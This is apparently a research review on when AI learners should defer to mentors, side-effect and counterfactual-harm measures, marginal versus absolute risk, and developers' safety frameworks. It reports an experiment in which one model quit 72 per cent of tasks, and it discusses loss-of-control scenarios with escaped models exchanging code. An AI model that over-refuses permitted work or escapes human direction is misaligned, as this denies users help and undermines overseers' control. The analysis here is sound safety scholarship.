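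The drawback is that the learner may ask many questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds and n = 1, that is about 32,000 questions, again ignoring constants. With n = 10 it is about 530,000, so the learner may ask in more than half of all rounds, and the bound on lost reward is just as weak. A useful description of a patient takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason. They suggest that a record of the mentor's past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

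### Learners that weigh hypotheses

Two earlier designs decide when to ask by using hypotheses about the world instead of distances. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99 per cent, and picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It lets the mentor decide if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than that worst result, or if every policy has a worst result of zero.

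In the long run, this learner does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. For any kind of event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will also probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers could not have described the event. One possible model matches the real world exactly until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can count against this model beforehand, so a pessimistic enough learner continues to consider it and expects no gain from causing the event. In the imitation theorem of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, an untestable hypothesis of the same form made it possible for a system to misbehave, but here it provides protection because the learner assumes the worst.

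The learner may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true model a probability of one in a thousand and the version with the disaster a probability of one in a million. For the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability, β must be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that it would help to have the mentor make every decision for a long period first, because this would raise the probability of the true model before the learner takes over. But nobody can compute these beliefs for a rich set of models, and the performance results apply only in the limit of infinite time.

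Kosoy proves a bound for finite horizons that compares the learner with the best policy rather than with the mentor. Her mentor, whom she calls an advisor, must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. A pharmacist who picks the ideal drug one time in ten, and never a lethal one, would qualify. The learner acts on its own only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible. Any such action is safe because the advisor never destroys long-term value. The learner can then outperform the advisor by working out which of the safe actions is best.

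For this stronger guarantee, Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Over a horizon of a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the learner asks about 32 times and loses about 3 per cent of the possible reward. But both figures grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses they are a thousand times larger, and the bound on lost reward falls to 10 per cent only at a horizon of about 10¹⁶ rounds.

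### Mentors who are wrong or out of their depth

The bounds of Plaut and colleagues hold for any mentor, good or bad. If the mentor has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the run and regret is at most 1 per cent, the learner's chance is at most 3 per cent. With a worse mentor, the guarantee can become empty. If each of the careful pharmacist's 10 harmful errors per 10,000 requests in the earlier example counts as a catastrophe, the pharmacist's chance of handling 10,000 requests without a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. Regret can't exceed that chance, so even a learner that poisons its first patient has almost no regret.

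Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They also prove the same bound for the sum of the payoffs, which is more useful when the mentor is imperfect. With the pharmacist as the mentor, this bound limits the learner to an expected 10 errors plus an amount that shrinks towards zero for longer runs.

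A mentor may also be less able than the learner could become. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues aim to match the mentor, so they don't guarantee finding a treatment that the mentor has overlooked. Cohen and Hutter prove that their learner can do better than its mentor in a simple case, where the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, even though one always earns twice as much as the other. The learner comes to choose the better action more than half the time. For harder tasks they argue only informally, on the grounds that people very often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain.

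New situations are a harder problem, because the learner asks about cases unlike any it has asked about before, and these may be new to the mentor too. The theorems assume the mentor is a fixed policy with an answer for every case. If the mentor guesses, its guess becomes the standard, and the learner reuses it in similar cases. The regret bound still holds, but the mentor itself is less likely to avoid catastrophe, and asking it more questions won't change that.

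Mentors can also be misled. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches a system and steps in when necessary may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Their design and the others here avoid this weakness because the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the learner's plan. But the mentor still needs an accurate view of the situation. If a busy pharmacist relies on a summary written by the system, and the summary omits an allergy, the pharmacist's answer will be right only for a patient without that allergy. The algorithms determine only when to ask, and the theorems assume that the mentor responds to the real case.

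### Knowing when to ask

All these guarantees depend on the learner noticing that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent ask an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels, and ran each method on 1,000 levels.

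Asking the mentor was always better than not asking. However, an agent that asked when it was uncertain what to do usually asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as using a detector for unusual observations. This is probably because the agent's internal representation left out the coin, which the agent had never needed to notice. When Trinh and colleagues trained a policy for asking on the test levels and gave it the raw image, it asked in 11.4 per cent of the steps where the coin was present and in none where it was absent. A similar policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent. A distance check based on such a representation would classify the new levels as familiar and let the agent continue.

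In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They trained more than 2,600 policies across 19 simulated environments. The learner never interacted with the expert during training, and the test tasks differed from the training tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed well below a policy trained under the test conditions.

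### When nobody can answer in time

In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers before the learner has to act, but a skidding car can't wait for an answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add that one human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. Their learner has no mentor, but in each round it can abstain, which earns no reward and does no harm. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar cases but may do unlimited damage elsewhere.

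A cautious learner that experiments only in cases not too far from familiar ones can provably bring its average regret to zero when the cases keep coming from one fixed distribution. But if every case is far from familiar, the learner provably has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, so its only prudent choice is to abstain forever. The approach also requires that abstaining be safe, which it is for a system that recommends treatments but not for a robot halfway through an operation.

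*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on 12 language models. It used 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts and door locks, with instructions that left out something important. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A model that quits explains its concerns, so quitting often amounts to asking the user a question.

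The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5, which started with the highest scores, went from 1.8 to 2.1 while quitting 12 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer. Helpfulness had little room to fall, since most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 before they could quit. The simulator was also designed to make failures likely, and an assistant that quit 72 per cent of ordinary requests would be of little use.

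## The world without the system as the comparator

If a system can safely abstain, its designers can compare each of its actions with what would have happened had it done nothing. Defenders of this comparator argue that only the difference a system makes should count. On their view, a pharmacy's software is not to blame for a patient who would have died whatever it did, and restricting a product that changes nothing protects nobody. They apply the comparator to single actions and to the release of whole models. In both cases, someone has to decide what the world without the system would have been like.

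### Three ways of doing nothing

A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase, because nobody mentioned the vase in its reward. Designers can't list every object a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a general penalty for disturbing the world, which changes the robot's reward to

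**task reward − β × distance between the actual state and a baseline state.**

The number β sets how much disturbance matters. One of the distance measures, relative reachability, averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out far more states. The robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

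The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if nothing else changes, but it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world cannot return to its starting state. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline therefore took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without interfering. Agents with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

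The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But if the robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that would smash it, this baseline causes a problem. The vase would have been broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline led to this behaviour. A medical system trained the same way might be rewarded once for curing a patient and then penalised for every day the patient survived.

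The stepwise inaction baseline compares the present with a world where the robot did nothing in the latest step but acted the same before it. The robot is then penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. A simple version of this baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating the future with and without the latest action and comparing the two at every later step.

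With that correction, relative reachability and stepwise inaction avoided the bad behaviour in all three of the main tests. The baseline still fails where doing nothing is disastrous. If a robot driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes and the passenger's coffee spills, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. A better default would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a default that works for every task.

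### Harm to one patient

Philosophers commonly define harm through a similar comparison, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They choose a default action, work out how the same person would have fared under it, and count only the cases where the person would have done better:

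**harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility).**

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
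| Survivors who would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Deaths among those who would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments raise the share of patients who survive by 30 percentage points over no treatment, so a learner that uses only survival rates can't distinguish them. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues build this preference into the objective by subtracting expected harm multiplied by λ, which sets how much worse it is to cause harm than to forgo an equal benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 2 would have to cure about 87 per cent of patients to be as good as treatment 1.

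Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so calculating this harm requires a causal model of how the treatment works. Richens and colleagues mostly assume the model is known, although they also give upper bounds on harm for cases where it isn't. They tested the idea on a model of drug doses learned from randomised trials. The harm-averse method found doses that were much safer than those chosen by average effect and just as effective.

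The result depends heavily on the default. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who sends the patient home does no harm, by definition. If the default is treatment 1, because that is standard care, sending patients home has an expected harm of 0.3, since the treatment would have saved 30 per cent of them. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a drug, and ordinary clinical practice for judging negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) treats this dependence as a natural part of the concept of harm, since failing to make someone better off is not always harm. It accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for example in cases of euthanasia, and so about whether anyone was harmed.

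An action that looks cautious can also be harmful by this definition. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the trade does no harm, but cancelling has an expected harm of about $51 because the investment would often have paid much more than $80. Similarly, a system that refuses every request is harmless only if the default is that nobody helps.

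### Marginal risk

A company deciding whether to release a model can ask the same question about society as a whole. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the term "marginal risk" into the debate over open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. They define it as the additional risk to society from these models relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. They were concerned that studies often showed that a model could help with something dangerous without checking whether people could already do it. For instance, a language model may give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but people can also find such information on the internet.

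Their assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long used such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone, and people were already being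 harmed. Both judgements date from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, and in a footnote Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Marginal risk therefore began as a way to assess what people might do with a model, and applying it to what a model might do by itself needs a separate argument.

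### Two baselines for a release

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers often confuse. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, or with only the technology of a past date such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

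The choice of baseline can change the estimated marginal risk several-fold. Suppose that a certain kind of attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding this year with 2023 technology and a 5 per cent chance with the riskiest models now available, and that a new model would raise it to 6 per cent. The new model's marginal risk is 5 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and 1 point against the post-AI baseline. If the new model were only as dangerous as the riskiest existing models, these figures would be 4 points and zero.

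A post-AI baseline is better for measuring what this particular release would change, while a pre-AI baseline is better for measuring how dangerous the technology has become. Each has a weakness like one that Krakovna and colleagues found in their robots. If a developer is judged against the world of 2023, it is held responsible for changes that other companies made, as the robot was for the customer eating the sushi. If it is judged against today's riskiest models, it is not held responsible for any danger that its rivals have already created, much as the driving robot is not penalized for spilling coffee that a crash would have spilled anyway.

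*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most companies' frameworks compare new models with earlier AI systems rather than with people or tools that don't use AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

### What companies have written about rivals

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. One of the six was Anthropic's, which the company revised in 2026. The clauses in the other five differ in what they compare and what follows from the comparison.

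| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Whether OpenAI may lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities | Whether safeguards against misuse, and security against theft, are adequate |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical risk threshold |
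| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | How much risk the model's capabilities pose |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold for weapons or cyberattacks |

The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from frameworks dated February 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

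OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability creates a new one. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may adjust its own requirements on three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets drops whenever the other developer's safeguards get weaker. The framework also lists the risk from other companies' models among the ordinary factors in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, without attaching these three conditions.

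Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses two baselines. It defines dangerous capabilities for misuse by the harm they add relative to a world without generative AI. When deciding whether safeguards are adequate, however, the company may consider whether another company's model is equally capable and easier to misuse. A model can therefore count as dangerous by the first baseline and still need fewer safeguards because such a rival exists.

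Under Meta's test, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, the attack could still happen if either model were absent, so, oddly, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Microsoft says only that it "considers" a model's extra capability over existing tools, so it is unclear how much weight it gives the comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the comparison makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Amazon doesn't mention rival models, but its phrase "existing tools" could include them.

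### Why a rival's weak safeguards might matter

The main defence of these clauses is that safeguards on one model do little good if an equally capable model lacks them. OpenAI notes that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Google DeepMind says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

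Suppose 100 groups want a model's help with an attack. Company A's safeguards stop 99 of them, but company B offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 100 groups can and will use B's model, A's safeguards prevent no attacks. They still cost money and take time, and they may block legitimate users. It seems A could remove them without reducing safety.

Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive, but they set out three things that a company would have to establish first:

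1. The rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold.
2. The rival has not applied equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies struggle to establish the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on exaggerated press releases or on tests that aren't comparable with its own. Safeguards are also hard to assess from outside, because developers keep some of them secret and can achieve similar protection by different methods. Even a company that was 90 per cent sure of each of the three points would be only 73 per cent sure of all three, assuming its errors were independent.

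Mistakes are also more likely to lower safeguards than to raise them, because competitive pressure gives a company reasons to overrate its own protections and underrate its rivals'. Williams and colleagues found nothing in the frameworks about how companies would deal with these difficulties.

### Conditions for misuse risk to stay the same

On the third point, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which lowering safeguards would not change the risk of misuse, even if both models really are equally capable.

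The first condition is that attackers know B's model could help them. If 20 of the 100 groups don't know this, about 80 get help while A keeps its safeguards, and all 100 get help once A removes them. A well-known company's model may be the only one that some attackers think of trying.

Switching must also be easy. The numbers are the same if the 20 groups know about B's model but can't use it. For example, if B's model is open, they may lack the computing equipment and expertise to run it, whereas A's model needs only an account. Williams and colleagues rate both conditions as questionable.

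They think the last condition, that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together, is unlikely to hold. Models with similar overall ability can have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two stages. A's model gives a 90 per cent chance of completing the first and a 50 per cent chance of completing the second, while B's model gives the reverse. Either model alone gives a 45 per cent chance of success, but an attacker who uses A's model for the first stage and B's for the second has an 81 per cent chance. In this case A's safeguards prevent many attacks, even though B's model is just as capable and has no safeguards.

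The argument can still meet these conditions for some threats. If a rival's open model is well known, easy to run and better at every stage of an attack, A's safeguards may well add very little protection. But the company has to show this for each threat separately, and a general finding that the two models are equally capable is not enough.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for matching a rival assumes that an attacker turned away by one model can go to another. Accidental harms don't involve this kind of substitution. Suppose that A and B each have 100 million conversations a month, and that a chatbot without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice once in every million. B's chatbot, which has no safeguards, gives such advice about 100 times a month, and if A removes its safeguards, its chatbot will do the same to A's own users. Those users weren't looking for bad advice,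 and B's carelessness didn't expose them to it. Williams and colleagues expect the same of other accidental harms, such as chatbots that worsen users' mental health.

Loss of control fits even less well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses this term for risks that arise when people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and a second model with the same independent risk raises the total to almost 2 per cent. The second model's marginal risk is therefore nearly as large as its absolute risk. The total could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse.

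Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They list rival models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards against misaligned models. For security against theft, they list rival models as a factor for both kinds of risk. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment. It covers every capability the company tracks, including biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement, and the company's safeguards are meant to stop both malicious users and misaligned models.

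### Three developers and one catastrophe

A laboratory with a 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic could not use marginal risk to excuse itself by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless. If their accidents are independent, each laboratory adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk. Some critics use this example to reject marginal risk altogether, on the grounds that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own, but marginal risk is consistent with that principle here.

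Marginal risk is more misleading when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe. Suppose three developers are trying to build an AI system that could kill everyone. Each independently has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, and all are equally likely to be first. The first system determines the outcome, because an aligned one will prevent later disasters. Each developer has only a 10 per cent chance of aligning its system well enough.

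| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Increase from the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If any one of the three developers dropped out, the total risk would fall by only 2.88 points. These three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, so more than 80 of the 89.28 points don't appear in any developer's assessment. A regulator that allowed every project with a marginal risk below 3 points would allow all three.

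The example shows that a low marginal risk is compatible with near-certain disaster, so the figure can't establish that a situation is safe. The figure is still correct if the other two developers will carry on regardless, since one developer could then lower the risk by only 2.88 points by dropping out. But the calculation assumes that they will, and changing one party's choices while holding everyone else's reactions fixed is the fault that policy regret was designed to correct. A developer that dropped out might persuade others to follow or make an agreement easier, and another entrant might make the race more reckless.

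The gap between marginal and total risk also depends on how likely disaster is. If each developer had a 1 per cent chance of building the system instead of 80 per cent, the total risk would be about 2.67 per cent and the third developer would add 0.88 points, about a third of the total. For small, independent risks, the marginal figures add up to roughly the total. They fall far short when any one of several developers would be enough to cause the disaster, or when all the developers rely on the same flawed technique and would fail together.

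Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold every operator liable anyway, and Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims.

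Marginal reasoning can also favour joining the race. If the third developer had a 50 per cent chance of having aligned its system, its entry would lower the risk of catastrophe from 86.4 to about 76 per cent, because it would sometimes finish before the two more dangerous developers. Any chance above about 19 per cent would lower the risk. Some people defend safety-minded companies by arguing that such a company's own contribution improves the odds. But the company has to estimate its own chance of success, with the biases that Williams and colleagues describe. If it believes the chance is 50 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, its entry raises the risk to 89.28 per cent.

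## An absolute ceiling on risk instead of a comparator

In the example of three developers racing to build the same dangerous system, each developer's marginal risk was below 3 percentage points, while the chance of catastrophe was about 89 per cent. People who favour an absolute ceiling think such cases show that comparing a system with its alternatives is the wrong test when the harm is catastrophic. Comparison makes sense for dispensing errors, because pharmacies and their patients have long accepted some of them. But nobody has agreed to accept any particular chance of an engineered pandemic, and a model half as likely to cause one as its rival may still be far too dangerous. On this view, the acceptable level of risk should be set in advance, and no system that exceeds it should run, however badly the alternatives perform.

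### A policy under the limit, or no solution

The technical form of this idea is the Seldonian algorithm, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of bad behaviour, g, scaled so that zero is the limit, and a permitted failure probability, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

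**Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.**

It usually does this with the held-out test described earlier for improving on a baseline, but the test now computes an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Suppose the pharmacy chain sets its ceiling at 20 harmful errors per 10,000 requests, with δ = 0.05. A candidate that makes 10 errors in 10,000 test requests passes, because the upper bound on its rate is about 17 per 10,000. A candidate that makes 5 errors in 5,000 has the same observed rate, but its upper bound is about 21, so the algorithm rejects it. A candidate tested on fewer requests needs a lower observed error rate to pass.

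The more usual approach subtracts a penalty for bad behaviour from the reward, so the user has to guess how large the penalty should be. Thomas and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm was penalised for dangerously low blood sugar but often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data.

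The limit in the insulin test was relative, because g was the new treatment's rate of low blood sugar minus the old treatment's. Another experiment used a fixed limit. When three standard methods predicted the grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams, they overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95 per cent probability. The framework works with either kind of limit, depending on how the user defines g, but it doesn't cover harms that the user never considered.

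### Ceilings in training from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. It builds on Safe RLHF, which uses human comparisons to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, with the harm score called the cost. Safe RLHF makes the language model as helpful as possible while trying to keep its average cost below a limit, but it gives no probability that the finished model will meet the limit.

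The new method, HC-RLHF, adds a held-out test. It also trains the candidate against a stricter limit, because a model checked repeatedly on the same data will look safer than it is. If costs have a standard deviation of 5 (an invented figure) and δ is 0.1, the average cost must be about 0.1 below the limit to pass a test on 4,000 responses, and about 0.65 below it to pass a test on 100.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. All 30 candidates passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent, just inside the permitted 10 per cent. In a second experiment, with a larger model, Chittepu and colleagues ran each method once at each of five increasingly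 strict limits, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The meaning of the ceiling is less clear. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, in which people mark one of two responses as more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so neither zero nor any other fixed limit on cost corresponds to a particular amount of harm. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful responses towards positive costs and harmless ones towards negative costs, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.

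The limit also applies to the average risk score. If 9,999 of 10,000 responses score −5 and one scores 1,000, the average is about −4.9, which still meets a limit of zero. The guarantee assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in training, but attackers have good reason to change that mix.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the averaging problem by returning to a comparator. It constrains the whole distribution of costs, aiming for a model that is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. This protects against rare, severe responses better than a limit on the average does, provided the reference model seldom produces them.

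*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed limit and gives it a clearer meaning by having evaluators judge whether each response meets the standard, as well as compare responses. With high probability, the method also keeps every model it tries during training within the limits, by adding a penalty that grows without bound as a model approaches a limit. In the paper's experiments, the method never crossed a limit, while a standard method did so repeatedly but came closer to the best achievable reward.

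Fixed limits of this kind need a lot of human judgement. When the permitted shortfall in reward is small, halving it multiplies the bound on the number of human answers by about 256. The method also needs a starting model already known to meet every limit, so someone has to measure its absolute risk before training begins.

Chittepu and colleagues count it as safe by definition when a Seldonian algorithm finds no solution, and suggest that a developer might then go back to the base model. But in a comparison of responses to 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged their HC-RLHF model more harmless than its starting model in 85 cases and less harmless in 7. Going back could therefore mean using a more harmful model than the one the test rejected. A ceiling protects people only if the fallback also meets it, or if they can do without the system.

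### Numbers in other industries, tiers in AI

Some industries have numerical ceilings on risk that don't depend on how safe competitors' products are. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect each kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

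GAMAB, the "globally at least as good" rule from European transport, compares a new system with existing ones, so its standard rises as railways improve. A fixed ceiling stays the same unless someone revises it. But GAMAB needs a comparable system with a tolerable record, which is easy to find for a railway but hard to find for the first AI system that can carry out research by itself.

A regulator setting a ceiling for AI would also have to decide what it applies to, such as each model or the whole industry. Suppose the regulator allows each model a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers each run five models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5 per cent in a year and 39 per cent in ten years. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole industry would allow each of the 50 models a risk of about 1 in 50,000, and the regulator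 would have to divide the limit again whenever someone released another model.

AI companies have mostly used tiers instead of numerical limits on risk. A tier pairs a dangerous capability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, with the safeguards a model with that capability must have. Developers can test for capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But someone still has to judge whether the risk remaining after each tier's safeguards is acceptable, and the tier doesn't show how much risk they were willing to accept.

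### Anthropic's promise and what replaced it

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the best-known promise of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy did not define "acceptable" numerically. It used tiers called AI Safety Levels, and implied that the company would pause if it could not put the next tier's safeguards in place in time.

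The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

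Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, and if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

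The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers would provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and would have security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. The recommendations still include a comparator. For instance, the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon depends on what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

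Anthropic's reports, due every three to six months, must still cover absolute risk. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its report must also cover:

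- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
- what benefits come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

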